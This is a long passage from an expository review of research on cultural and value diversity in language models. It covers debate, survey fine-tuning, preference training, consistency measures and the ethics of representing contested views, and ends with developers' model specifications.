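Convergence is a loss when the agents are supposed to represent different populations, but it can help when a question has a correct answer. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) used debate to improve judgements about etiquette in 75 countries. The test has about 2,600 short stories, each with a country and a rule, such as a local custom for receiving guests. The model must decide whether the behaviour in the story follows the rule, breaks it, or does neither.

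The procedure has four steps:

1. Two different models each give an answer and a short explanation.
2. Each model comments on the other's answer.
3. Each model reads both comments and gives a final answer.
4. If the final answers differ, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, reads the exchange and decides.

Ki and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of seven models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A single model given the rule was right about 67% of the time on average, while the debates ended with the right answer 76.3% of the time. The shares below, calculated from the paper's counts for all the pairs, show what happened to disagreement.

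| Stage | Both right | Both wrong | One right, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 29.5% | 14.5% | 56.0% |
| After the exchange | 63.7% | 17.5% | 18.8% |

A single exchange removed two thirds of the initial disagreement, mostly in favour of the right answer. The share of stories that both models got wrong also rose slightly, so agreement after a debate doesn't guarantee accuracy. The larger model then settled about two thirds of the remaining disputes correctly. Further exchanges didn't help the one pair that Ki and colleagues tested over several rounds, whose accuracy was 79.7% after one round and 79.5% after five.

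Debate also made accuracy a little more even across cultures. Average accuracy for the eight cultural groups, relative to the English-speaking countries, rose from 0.960 with single models to 0.972 with debate. But Gemma 2 27B alone was right 79.2% of the time, more often than the average debate it judged. Debate also took about six times as long as a single small model, so its advantage is clearest when no larger model is available.

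The stories test whether a model can apply a known custom, and the prompt describes the supplied rule as always accurate. No such rule exists for whether divorce is justifiable, so the same procedure would produce agreement there without making the answer more correct. Models seem to converge on values, not only on verdicts. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models that disagreed about a moral case cited values that became 30% to 60% more similar as they reached a consensus.

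Some systems aim for this convergence. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, have Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian agents answer a question about everyday life. The agents then read one another's replies and revise their own, with instructions to look for common ground and turn culture-specific details into general principles. Another model merges the results into one answer. With GPT-4o and English questions, the share of answers judged by language models to be free of cultural bias rose from 47.6% to 57.6%. However, one judge considered 11% of the merged answers free of bias, while another considered 99% of the same answers free of it.

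A neutral answer may suit a question about holiday food, since a good reply can mention dishes from several regions. For value questions, *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a genuine conflict should stay visible, because the people involved disagree partly about which facts matter. If one agent considers divorce a private choice and another considers it a breach of duty to the family, a merged answer based on a general principle, such as respect for families, could satisfy both. That answer would leave out the disagreement the five agents were meant to represent.

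## Fine-tuning on survey answers

Prompts, languages and groups of agents all leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, which changes the probabilities it gives to each answer. A model whose answers do not match those of Nigerians or Bolivians, for example, can be trained on their survey answers. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of training improves the match but makes the model's answers far more uniform.

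They trained six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on the World Values Survey. The training data consisted of answers from 20 respondents in each of 14 countries to 31 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and elections. With three wordings of each question, this made 24,324 examples. The test used the same questions but 80 other respondents per country. Each prompt described one of them by country, region, age, sex, social class, education and marital status, and told the model to answer as that person.

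Both scores in the study are calculated from soft accuracy, which measures how similar two answers are. For questions with ordered options, soft accuracy is 1 − |a − b|/(K − 1), where a and b are the two answers and K is the number of options. On a four-option question, neighbouring answers score 0.67 and opposite extremes score 0. For questions without an order, soft accuracy is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. The alignment score is the average soft accuracy between the model's answer and the answer of the person described, multiplied by 100. The diversity score is 100 minus the average soft accuracy between the model's answers for two personas from different countries.

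Alignment rose for every model, by between 1.7 points (Gemma 2) and 11.9 points (Mistral). The table shows how the variety of answers changed.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Options used before | Options used after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
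| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| People | 37.9 | | 3.61 | |

A second round of training left out the American and Australian respondents and produced much the same result, so the uniformity does not come from those two countries dominating the data. Gemma 2 gained 2.2 points of alignment in that round, while its diversity fell to 0.5. The trade-off appears when each model is compared with itself before and after training. Across models, however, the study of agent groups found hardly any correlation between alignment and diversity.

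The human reference also helps in interpreting the alignment scores. Two people from different countries differ by 37.9 on average, so their answers have an average soft accuracy of 62.1. If a person from another country answered in place of each respondent, the alignment score would be about 62. After the second round of training, Llama 3 scored 68.0 and Mistral 69.9, so a model can score higher than a person from another country even when it gives nearly everyone the same answer.

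### Why accuracy favours a single answer

In the earlier example, people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four ordered options. If the persona gives no information about which answer a given person chose, and the model picks option k with probability m_k while people pick it with probability h_k, the expected share of exact matches is Σ m_k h_k. This is a weighted average of the human shares, so it is highest when the model always picks the most common answer.

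With soft accuracy, each option k earns the model the average partial credit it would receive across the whole population. The best single answer is the median, because it has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers. The invented example gives these scores:

| Model | Exact match | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always option 1 (most common answer) | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Always option 2 (median answer) | 0.30 | 0.73 |
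| Human split | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Even guessing | 0.25 | 0.58 |

On both measures, a model that perfectly reproduces the population's answers scores worse than a model with no diversity. Better personas reduce the problem, because it then arises only among people who share a description. For example, a model could gain accuracy by giving religious and secular personas different answers, but it would still gain nothing by reproducing the disagreement among people with the same description.

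### Sampled answers or the most likely option

The scores favour giving the same answer every time, but the training does not necessarily do so. Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, −Σ h_k ln m_k, which is lowest when the model's probabilities m_k equal the human shares h_k. A model trained perfectly on the invented example would give option 1 a probability of 40%, not 100%.

Whether a test shows this depends on how the researchers read the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model always gave its most probable answer. The perfectly trained model would then answer 1 every time and score 0 for diversity, while the human reference includes all the disagreement between individuals. Sampling at temperature 1, or recording the probabilities, would have made the comparison fairer.

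The models' answers before training were also taken at temperature 0, so their greater variety came from changes in persona and wording that changed the most likely answer. Some of that variety may have come from unstable answers rather than knowledge of how people differ. Demographic details predict opinions poorly, so a well-trained model should often have the same most likely answer for most personas in a country.

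This explains the loss of diversity within countries better than the loss between them. Where countries differ in their most common answer, the models' top answer should differ too, yet the trained models used little more than one option per question. Comparing the models' diversity scores with the score for each country's most common answer could show how many of these differences the models missed.

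Some answers do not fit the decoding explanation. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of people chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time. "Trust somewhat" is both the median and the most common answer, and it would earn a higher soft accuracy (about 0.79, against 0.74), which counts against Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that the models' answer covers the neighbouring opinions. The reported percentages match 14, 7 and 4 people out of 26, so the example may describe a small subgroup whose views differ from those in the training data. On a question about attending religious services, Qwen3 mostly gave an answer that only 6% of people choose. These answers look like errors that neither the score nor the decoding rewards.

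The paper also says that a diversity score below 11 implies a probability of over 90% that two answers are identical. That would hold if every difference counted in full, but soft accuracy gives partial credit. On a four-option question, answers one step apart count as a third of a full difference, so the score can be 10 when 30% of pairs differ by one step. On a ten-point question, it can be 10 when 90% of pairs do. The number of options used is better evidence that the answers were nearly uniform, at least for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

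### Preference pairs and rewards

Ziaei tested the effect of decoding directly. Two models were trained with DPO on pairs of survey answers and then answered six new questions. For Tulu 3 70B, accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, while the ratio of the standard deviation of its answers to that of human answers fell from 0.64 to 0.50. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of its answers and brought the ratio to 0.51. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65. The models' probability distributions over answers had themselves become narrow.

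The way the pairs were built can explain this. The chosen answer is a respondent's own, and the rejected one is a different answer from another respondent. If personas carry no information, option a beats option b with odds of (1 − h_b)/(1 − h_a), or 1.17 for the two most common answers in the invented example. At its optimum, DPO raises these odds to the power 1/β, where β is the penalty for moving away from the original model. Ziaei used a β of 0.05, which makes the power 20. A model that began with equal probabilities would then give option 1 a probability of about 95%. Real training stops well before that point, but it moves the model in the same direction.

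A reward meant to reflect the human distribution made the results worse. In one reinforcement learning run, the reward for each answer was the share of people in the same country who gave it, divided by the share who gave the most common answer. In the invented example, always choosing option 1 gets a reward of 1, while answering in the same proportions as people gets 0.75 on average. The reward is exact-match accuracy on another scale, and Qwen's ratio fell to 0.21, as expected.

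A baseline that always predicts a question's most common answer matches 52.6% of respondents. One that predicts each country's most common answer matches 63.2%, but predicts no variation within a country. Tulu's accuracy of 57.9% lies between the two.

The loss was greatest in Nigeria, where Tulu kept 11% of the human spread. Ziaei estimates that a model predicting the average answer for each persona would keep about 31%, and concludes that Tulu doesn't use information in the Nigerian personas. This conclusion doesn't quite follow, because exact-match accuracy is highest when a model gives the most common answer for each persona, and that answer can be the same for every persona even when the averages differ.

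### When more data restores the spread

Supervised training can produce the opposite result. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on two American surveys and part of the World Values Survey. They measured the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. This probability is Σ m_k² for the model and 0.30 for the invented human split. The ratio of the model's probability to the human one is 1 if the model's spread is right and more than 1 if it is too narrow.

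Before training, the median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the models and already close to 1 for the fourth. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four stayed within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Smaller training sets could move the ratio further from 1, and the fourth model's rose to 2.22 at one point.

The models' answer distributions also moved closer to people's, which matching the spread alone would not guarantee. The median share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match fell from 32–76% to 6–11%. Those figures include people whose answers the models were trained on. For respondents not used in training, the share fell to 19–28%, though chance may have inflated it because the groups were small.

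The error in the model's spread is also limited, because the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from people to the model. At a divergence of 0.01, the gap cannot exceed 0.1. Training that brings the model close to the human distribution must therefore also bring its spread close to the human spread.

Skobelev and colleagues used the probabilities of the answers rather than only the most likely answer, which may explain much of the conflict with the flattening result. The six flattened models had more than 3,000 training examples, so their probabilities may also have been more varied than their answers, but nobody has reported checking this. The new study also tested on the same questions it used in training, so it doesn't show that the spread would carry over to new questions, which Ziaei's test required.

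### A proposed cause inside the network

Neural networks tend to learn low-rank solutions, meaning that their internal vectors vary along few independent directions. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that this causes the flattening: fine-tuning has few directions left to use, so the model keeps the dominant values and discards the rest.

To examine this, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons active before training were still among the most active afterwards, and there were less than half as many newly active neurons as in the original set. They describe this as consistent with the hypothesis, not as causal proof. The drop in active neurons could be a result of the model giving everyone the same answer, instead of the cause.

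The other fine-tuning study makes a strict version of the hypothesis unlikely. It used LoRA, a method that allows only low-rank changes to a model's weights, and altered less than 1% of the parameters. The model's answers still varied as much as people's did. A narrow update evidently doesn't force a model into a single answer, although the rank of the weight changes is not the same as the rank of the internal vectors.

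### PLURAL: from survey answers to advice

Most users ask for advice instead of filling in questionnaires, so *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned survey answers from 100 respondents in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 training examples. A language model received a respondent's profile and answers, then wrote a realistic request for advice, one reply that fits the person's values and one that conflicts with them. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike.

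The data kept much of the survey's variety. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from in 78% of cases, compared with 89% using the original answers and 20% by chance. Distances between respondents from the same country also had a similar distribution to those in the survey.

The researchers then used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They tested the models on 900 everyday dilemmas covering nine cultural dimensions, such as attitudes to hierarchy and competition, and measured error against country scores from a separate study of managers. The average error fell by 15.7% for Japan and by up to 27.7% for India. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan had an estimated 66% probability of judging the trained model's replies more typical of their country than the original model's.

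But the five models barely differed from one another. The real country profiles were 0.494 points apart on average on the seven-point scale, while the models were only 0.089 points apart, or 18% of the real gap. Supervised training on the preferred replies preserved 23% of the real gap after one pass through the data and 30% after two, which suggests that the training method causes part of the loss.

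Given these distances, training on another country's data would have produced about three quarters of India's improvement. India's error fell from 1.304 to 0.943, while a model trained for another country, at the average distance of 0.089, would have an error for India of at most 1.032. Agarwal and colleagues checked diversity within countries in the data but not in the trained models.

### Training methods designed to keep variety

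DPO exaggerates small majorities, and one remedy is to change its objective. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) splits the usual penalty into two parts, one that rewards varied output and one that keeps the model close to the original. Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer one of two replies about divorce, and that the original model gives both the same probability. Standard training with a β of 0.1 raises the odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, which gives the preferred reply a probability of 98%. When the weight on the reward for variety is set to 1, its probability is 60%.

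Matching the raters exactly is not always best, because some of their disagreement is error. In the dataset used for the tests, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and a setting between the two extremes worked best.

Other methods reward variety directly. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) builds it into preference training, while *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) includes it in the reward for reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, the second method raised the share of problems solved on the first try by 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points, and the share solved at least once in 128 tries by 7.6 to 10.2 points. In mathematics, correct answers can be used to separate useful variety from mistakes, but value questions need human data for this, which rewarding variety doesn't provide.

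*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on value questions. Its training data combine more than 40 sources in which many answers are valid, including surveys, individual preferences and random draws. Each example contains a description of the source followed by several answers in random order, and the model learns to predict only the answers. It has only the description when predicting the first answer, so it does best by matching the source's distribution of answers. It can then use earlier answers to improve its predictions of later ones.

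The table compares base models, the developers' chatbots and models after Spectrum Tuning, using data from sources that Spectrum Tuning did not train on. The first three columns show the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' and people's distributions of answers to cross-national opinion questions, where lower is better. The last three show how often the model correctly predicted a person's answer to a World Values Survey question from their other answers.

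| Model | Base | Chatbot | Spectrum | Base, individual | Chatbot, individual | Spectrum, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |

Spectrum Tuning produced answer distributions much closer to people's than the chatbots' were, without losing accuracy on individuals. Its advantage over base models was small, and absent for Qwen3 on the opinion questions. But the divergence is calculated only over valid answers, which received more than 90% of the probability after Spectrum Tuning and only about half in base models.

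The method normally starts from a base model, but it also worked on finished chatbots. Their average divergence across all the distribution tests fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as for models that started from the base. The narrowing caused by ordinary chatbot training is therefore largely reversible on such tasks. However, the resulting models do worse than chatbots on general ability tests and often fail to follow exact instructions, such as a request to answer in five words.

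## Weighing diversity against consistency and accuracy

Spectrum Tuning restores much of the variety that chatbot training removes, but the resulting models follow exact instructions less well. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on what the extra variety consists of. The table compares the main experiments on the six approaches. Accuracy means cultural alignment, except where the table mentions maths.

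| Approach | What the researchers varied | Diversity they scored | Human reference for diversity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several answers in one prompt (Zhang, Milli and colleagues) | Four replies written together instead of separately | Sets of four that include a traditional reply: 15% before, 60% after | None for this score | Not measured |
| Random memory (Liu and colleagues) | Earlier answers, decoding settings and city | Different responses to one question for one country: 0% before, about 90% after | None | Closer to people than single-answer prompts, less close than a list of 20 answers |
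| Several languages (Wang, Pan and colleagues) | Prompt language and cultural cue | Entropy of three answers to one statement, GPT-4o: 0.08 before, 0.30 after | None | Not measured for values; maths scores about 5% lower for two models |
| Survey personas (Abels and colleagues) | Real respondents' values added to the country name | Variance within a country: closer to people's, but still too low before calibration | Yes | Error in national averages: 15.4% before, 10.8% after |
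| Groups of agents (Xu, Zhang and colleagues) | The country each of five agents answers for | Distance between agents from different countries: at most 36.12 on a single model | Yes (44.07, from modal answers) | Hardly related to diversity across 18 models (correlation −0.12) |
| Fine-tuning (Zhang, Xu and Zhang) | Training on survey answers | Difference between personas from different countries, Mistral: 26.9 before, 5.7 after | Yes (37.9) | Alignment 1.7 to 11.9 points higher |

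The diversity scores can't be ranked against one another because each compares different answers. The last two columns are more useful. Researchers compared both diversity and alignment before and after the change only for survey personas and fine-tuning, measuring each against human answers. Personas improved both. Fine-tuning improved alignment but made the answers nearly uniform. So there is no fixed trade-off between diversity and accuracy.

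The source of the variety probably explains the difference. A survey persona adds information about a real person, so at least some of the added variety reflects real differences between people. The random memory adds little such information, since switching it off removed nearly all the variety but hardly changed the distance from people's answers. Some variety is noise, as when five agents for the same country still disagreed. The accuracy score also overstates how well fine-tuning works, because a model scores higher if it gives everyone a typical answer.

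Alignment alone can also mislead. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compares models with countries on six cultural dimensions, and the models' answers for all the countries sat close together near the middle of the scale. Suppose three countries average 3, 5 and 7 on the divorce question. A model that answers 5 for all three erases the differences between them, and a model that answers 1, 5 and 9 doubles those differences, but both are off by 1.33 on average.

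The study therefore combines a model's error with its distance from the global average in a ratio. This penalises a model for staying close to that average, but it can also reward exaggeration. In the example, answers of 4, 5 and 6 have half the error of 1, 5 and 9, yet a ratio calculated from the averages would favour 1, 5 and 9. Reporting error and distance separately is safer.

### The same answer to a reworded question

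Consistency can mean giving the same answer to a reworded question, keeping one simulated person's values coherent, or producing the same distribution of answers when a survey is repeated. Most of the apparent conflict between consistency and diversity comes from treating these three meanings as one.

In 2024, researchers disagreed about whether models were consistent enough to have values. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested this in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, using about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. GPT-4 wrote or translated most of the questions. They compared each model's answers to paraphrases of a question, to different questions on the same topic, to multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and to translations into four languages. Their score, based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the answers lie from a common centre.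 It is 0 when the answers don't change and about 0.46 when a model switches completely between supporting and opposing something.

Large models, including GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, were at least as consistent as the 165 people who answered the questions on US topics. Across different questions on the same topic, average inconsistency was 0.29 for people, 0.19 for the Llama 3 chatbot and 0.12 for its base model. The chatbot's inconsistency varied widely by topic. It was about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, compared with about 0.2 and 0.1 for the base model. Some inconsistency between questions is reasonable, since a person can think euthanasia is wrong and still want it to be legal.

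The comparison favours the models, though, because people gave a single answer to each question, while Moore and colleagues used probabilities for the models. A person who switched from yes to no counted as having changed completely. A model that shifts from 60% yes to 40% yes has also changed its leading answer, but would score only about 0.07. A model that was evenly split on every question would look perfectly consistent, which may partly explain why base models did so well.

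Changes in layout seem to reduce consistency more than paraphrases do. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, 180 survey questions. They reversed the order of the four options, or asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a study finds that a model is closer to Jordan than to Japan, the order of the options may therefore explain the result.

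They found similar instability when the models made choices instead of stating values. For each of Hofstede's six dimensions, GPT-4o rewrote job application letters to make 100 pairs with contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The models then said which applicant they preferred. Changing the number of points on the rating scale significantly affected the preferences on five dimensions. Three other changes each affected three dimensions: rating the letters separately instead of comparing them, giving reasons before the rating, and answering as a career coach or job applicant instead of a hiring manager. The change of role is a debatable test, because a coach and a manager might sensibly look for different things in a letter.

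The response options also affect the results. Mazeika and colleagues forced models to choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that GPT-4o valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues later repeated the comparison for 11 countries with a four-point scale and again found a ranking. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it every time and the ranking disappeared. This shows that a forced choice can produce between-culture differences that the model would not otherwise express. The model may still be biased, since training may have taught it that neutrality is the safe answer.

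None of this is an argument against diversity among simulated people, but only differences between personas should count as diversity. Suppose two personas each answer a ten-point question in two layouts. If one answers 2 and 4 and the other answers 6 and 8, the four answers have a variance of 5, and 4 of that comes from the difference between the personas. If one answers 2 and 8 and the other answers 4 and 6, the variance is still 5, but it all comes from the layout because the personas have the same average. A diversity score that pools the four answers is the same in both cases. Asking every persona the question in several layouts makes it possible to separate the variation due to personas from the variation due to layout.

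Diversity conflicts with consistency when one assistant, with no persona, draws its answer from the opinions of a population. If 60% of people favour one answer and 40% the other, two runs will contradict each other 48% of the time. This variation is correct in a simulated survey but makes the assistant a poor adviser.

### Coherent values within one simulated person

A simulated person should also give answers that fit together. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tested this using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges 19 basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, while opposite ones conflict. For example, someone who values independence usually also likes novelty and cares less about conformity.

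Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, filled in a questionnaire with 57 items, three for each value, in a single session. Each item describes a person, and the model rates from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to itself. The researchers ran each of five prompts 300 times per model at each of two temperatures. One prompt contained only the instructions. Each of the other four added either a name, demographic details with a job and hobby, a short biography written by the model, or a "value anchor", an instruction to answer as a person with one particular priority, such as obeying all rules and laws.

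They then calculated the correlation between each pair of values across the 300 runs. Multidimensional scaling turned the correlations into a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together. They rotated and shifted each map to fit the human map, which came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, as closely as possible. They then added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps. The table gives the results at a temperature of 0.7. Lower figures mean a more human pattern.

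| Model | Instructions only | Name | Demographic details | Biography | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

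The value anchor gave the best or nearly the best result with every model. It names only one priority, but the models generally also rated neighbouring values high and distant ones lower, so they had evidently learned which values go together. With instructions alone, the runs barely differed, and GPT-4 ranked rule-following first of the 19 values, whereas people rank it 16th.

Rozen and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe it as a diverse population of coherent individuals. The anchors come from the same theory as the questionnaire, so the researchers supplied the dimension along which the simulated people differ. The 300 runs use only about 19 anchors, and at a temperature of 0, runs with the same anchor should be nearly identical. The anchors also cover the values evenly, while real people hold some priorities far more often than others. The simulated relationships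 between values can therefore be accurate even if the share of people who prioritise each value is wrong.

Still, the experiment shows that simulated people can differ from one another while each remains coherent. Coherence limits which answers one person can give together, but not how widely answers to a single question vary between people. It does rule out some ways of adding variety, such as raising the temperature.

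Perfect coherence would also be unrealistic. The people in the study by Moore and colleagues were less consistent within a topic than the Llama 3 chatbot, though the scoring accounts for part of the difference. A simulated conservative who gives the conservative answer to every question is closer to a stereotype than to a typical respondent.

### The same distribution when a survey is repeated

Two research teams that survey different people in the same country a month apart expect similar percentages for each answer. A simulated survey should meet the same standard. That is compatible with diversity, because answers can vary to any degree within each survey as long as the share of each answer stays similar between surveys.

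How close the shares should be depends on the number of answers. When opinion is evenly divided, two samples of 1,000 independent answers will differ by less than 4.4 percentage points 95% of the time. With 20 answers each, that limit rises to 31 points. A model that always gives the same answer will pass the test, so stability is useful only if the spread of answers is also realistic. People's opinions change over the decades, so a good simulation should follow new survey data when the survey is repeated years later.

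The comparison also has to be between distributions. Khan and colleagues told the five models to answer as people from each of 15 countries and measured the distance between the models' answers and the human ones. The average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. Using software to optimise the prompt with example answers lowered this ratio to 1.94. They conclude that people from another country are a better stand-in for a population than a model prompted to represent it.

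That may be true, but the ratio probably exaggerates the problem. The human figures are presumably national averages, while each model gave a single answer at temperature 0. In a country where half the people choose 1 and half choose 4, the average is 2.5, which is far from every resident's answer, so real individuals would fail this test too. Comparing the models' probabilities with the national percentages would have been fairer.

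### Which questions deserve varied answers

So far the argument has taken for granted that people's disagreement should show up in a model's answers. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, had to decide which questions this applies to when they built Re³Culture. The dataset contains answers from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to over 6,000 questions about concrete situations. They classify candidate questions by what happens when reasonable people rank the relevant values differently:

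- One judgement dominates, and the reasons for it are much the same.
- People reach the same decision, but for different reasons and by different means.
- People reach different decisions.

They discard questions of the first kind, because these reveal little about culture. To classify a question, they have several models answer it, both by default and in the role of people from different cultures. Each answer ranks two to four principles and states a position. Three models act as judges. Members of each community then choose among the remaining questions.

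"Is murder wrong?" belongs in the first group. Moore and colleagues likewise treat opposition to murder as uncontroversial. However, people agree partly because "murder" means a killing that the speaker regards as wrongful or illegal. They disagree about whether a doctor may end the life of a dying patient who asks for it. A model should give the same answer about murder on every run, and a higher diversity score on that question would only mean more errors.

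Counting answers can miss diversity in the reasons behind them. Asked whether adult children should help a parent who can no longer cope alone, most people would presumably say yes. But they may be moved by gratitude, religious duty or affection, and they may help in different ways. A yes-or-no survey would miss these differences. In a real example from Yao and colleagues, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, but the first stressed accuracy and the second public order. On such questions, a model should give varied reasons for the same verdict.

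The World Values Survey's question about whether divorce is justifiable clearly leads to different decisions, but adding details can change that. Far more people would presumably accept divorcing a violent spouse than divorcing one who has become dull. The class therefore depends on a question's wording, and a subject such as "divorce" or "family" has no single class.

In the Re³Culture data, the values people put first depended heavily on context. Their answers to a general values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would prioritise in a concrete situation only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Independence mattered about three times as much to participants as conformity in personal life choices, but conformity came out slightly ahead on law and social justice. A persona built from general survey answers may therefore be a weak guide to the advice the person it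 represents would give or want.

The classification relies on models to reveal the range of human judgement, but the same study finds that simulated communities are less varied than real ones. If people disagree about a question but the models don't, the procedure can place it in the first group and drop it before any participant sees it. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable. Kenyans, for example, disagreed widely about whether a man may beat his wife, so the question is disputed if measured by disagreement alone, but most people who write rules for AI systems would still put it in the first group.

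### Proportion, moral truth and endorsement

One response to the Kenyan answers is that a model should represent them as they are, with each side of a disagreement represented in proportion to the number of people who hold it. A few companies supply the models that more than a billion people use, and nobody elected those companies to decide moral questions. If engineers can leave out a view because they find it backward, they could also leave out views that later turn out to be right.

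The percentage of people who hold a view doesn't justify it. If 70% of a country would deny a minority some right, a politician could learn a good deal from that figure about the next election, but nothing about whether the minority should have the right. The percentages also depend on which population researchers choose to count, and they can't use a survey to make that choice.

Others hold that some judgements are true whatever people think. Beating one's wife was wrong in societies that approved of it, and it would be wrong if everyone approved. A model that endorsed wife-beating in proportion to public support for it would then give false answers some of the time, much like a model that got sums wrong as often as people do.

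This position leaves room for varied answers. Someone who believes in moral truth can admit that they don't know the truth about euthanasia or divorce, and can want a model to set out the competing arguments for that reason. Disagreement among thoughtful people is some evidence that a question is hard. The usual objection to this position concerns who decides which judgements are settled. Past societies were very confident about moral views that most people now reject, and a model that gives everyone the same answer could make such a mistake harder to correct.

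A third position separates reports of values from endorsements of them, which avoids part of the dispute. "In this survey, many Kenyans said that wife-beating can sometimes be justified" is a factual claim. A model can report it accurately while judging that view wrong, as a historian might. Both other camps can accept such reports, which are usually enough for survey research.

The distinction between reporting an opinion and expressing one works less well in conversation. When a model answers as a persona, the user sees a first-person opinion without the percentage or framing that would mark it as a report. Repeating an opinion may also persuade users. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which opinionated writing assistants shifted users' views and inconsistent advice from a model affected people's moral judgements. Choosing which views to report is also a value judgement. The distinction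 is sound, but developers have to make it visible to users.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values so that they can exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

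Two of the five values are directly relevant to contested questions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and says that care includes following relevant social norms. These two values can conflict. For example, if a user is married to an eldest son and her community expects her to look after his parents, a model that follows the norm will give her different advice from one that puts her own choice first. The revised Spec also explains how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what a user wants, which makes the model more likely to agree with the user's own views unless something else counteracts this.

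An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec included the rule that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". OpenAI quoted this rule in a 2025 study comparing people's rankings of replies with those of a model applying the Spec, and acknowledged that the Spec inevitably leaves room for interpretation. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, but objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. This is a serious gap for contested value questions, because the difficult cases are the ones where the values conflict.

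Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. By default, Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and avoid volunteering its own opinion on divisive political issues. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly. This guidance is close to separating reports from endorsements, and to the Overton aim of showing the range of reasonable views.

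### One decision, three uses

People reach different decisions about whether a parent who can no longer live alone should move in with an adult child, and three users might ask a model this question for quite different purposes.

A social scientist might use a language model to simulate how a country's people would answer a survey question with options from "always" to "never". The simulated answers should match the human distribution as closely as possible. Earth mover's distance is a suitable measure because the options are ordered, and it should be low within age groups and regions as well as for the whole country. The answers also need to be stable. If reversing the order of the options shifts them by more than the difference between two countries, the simulation can't measure that difference reliably.

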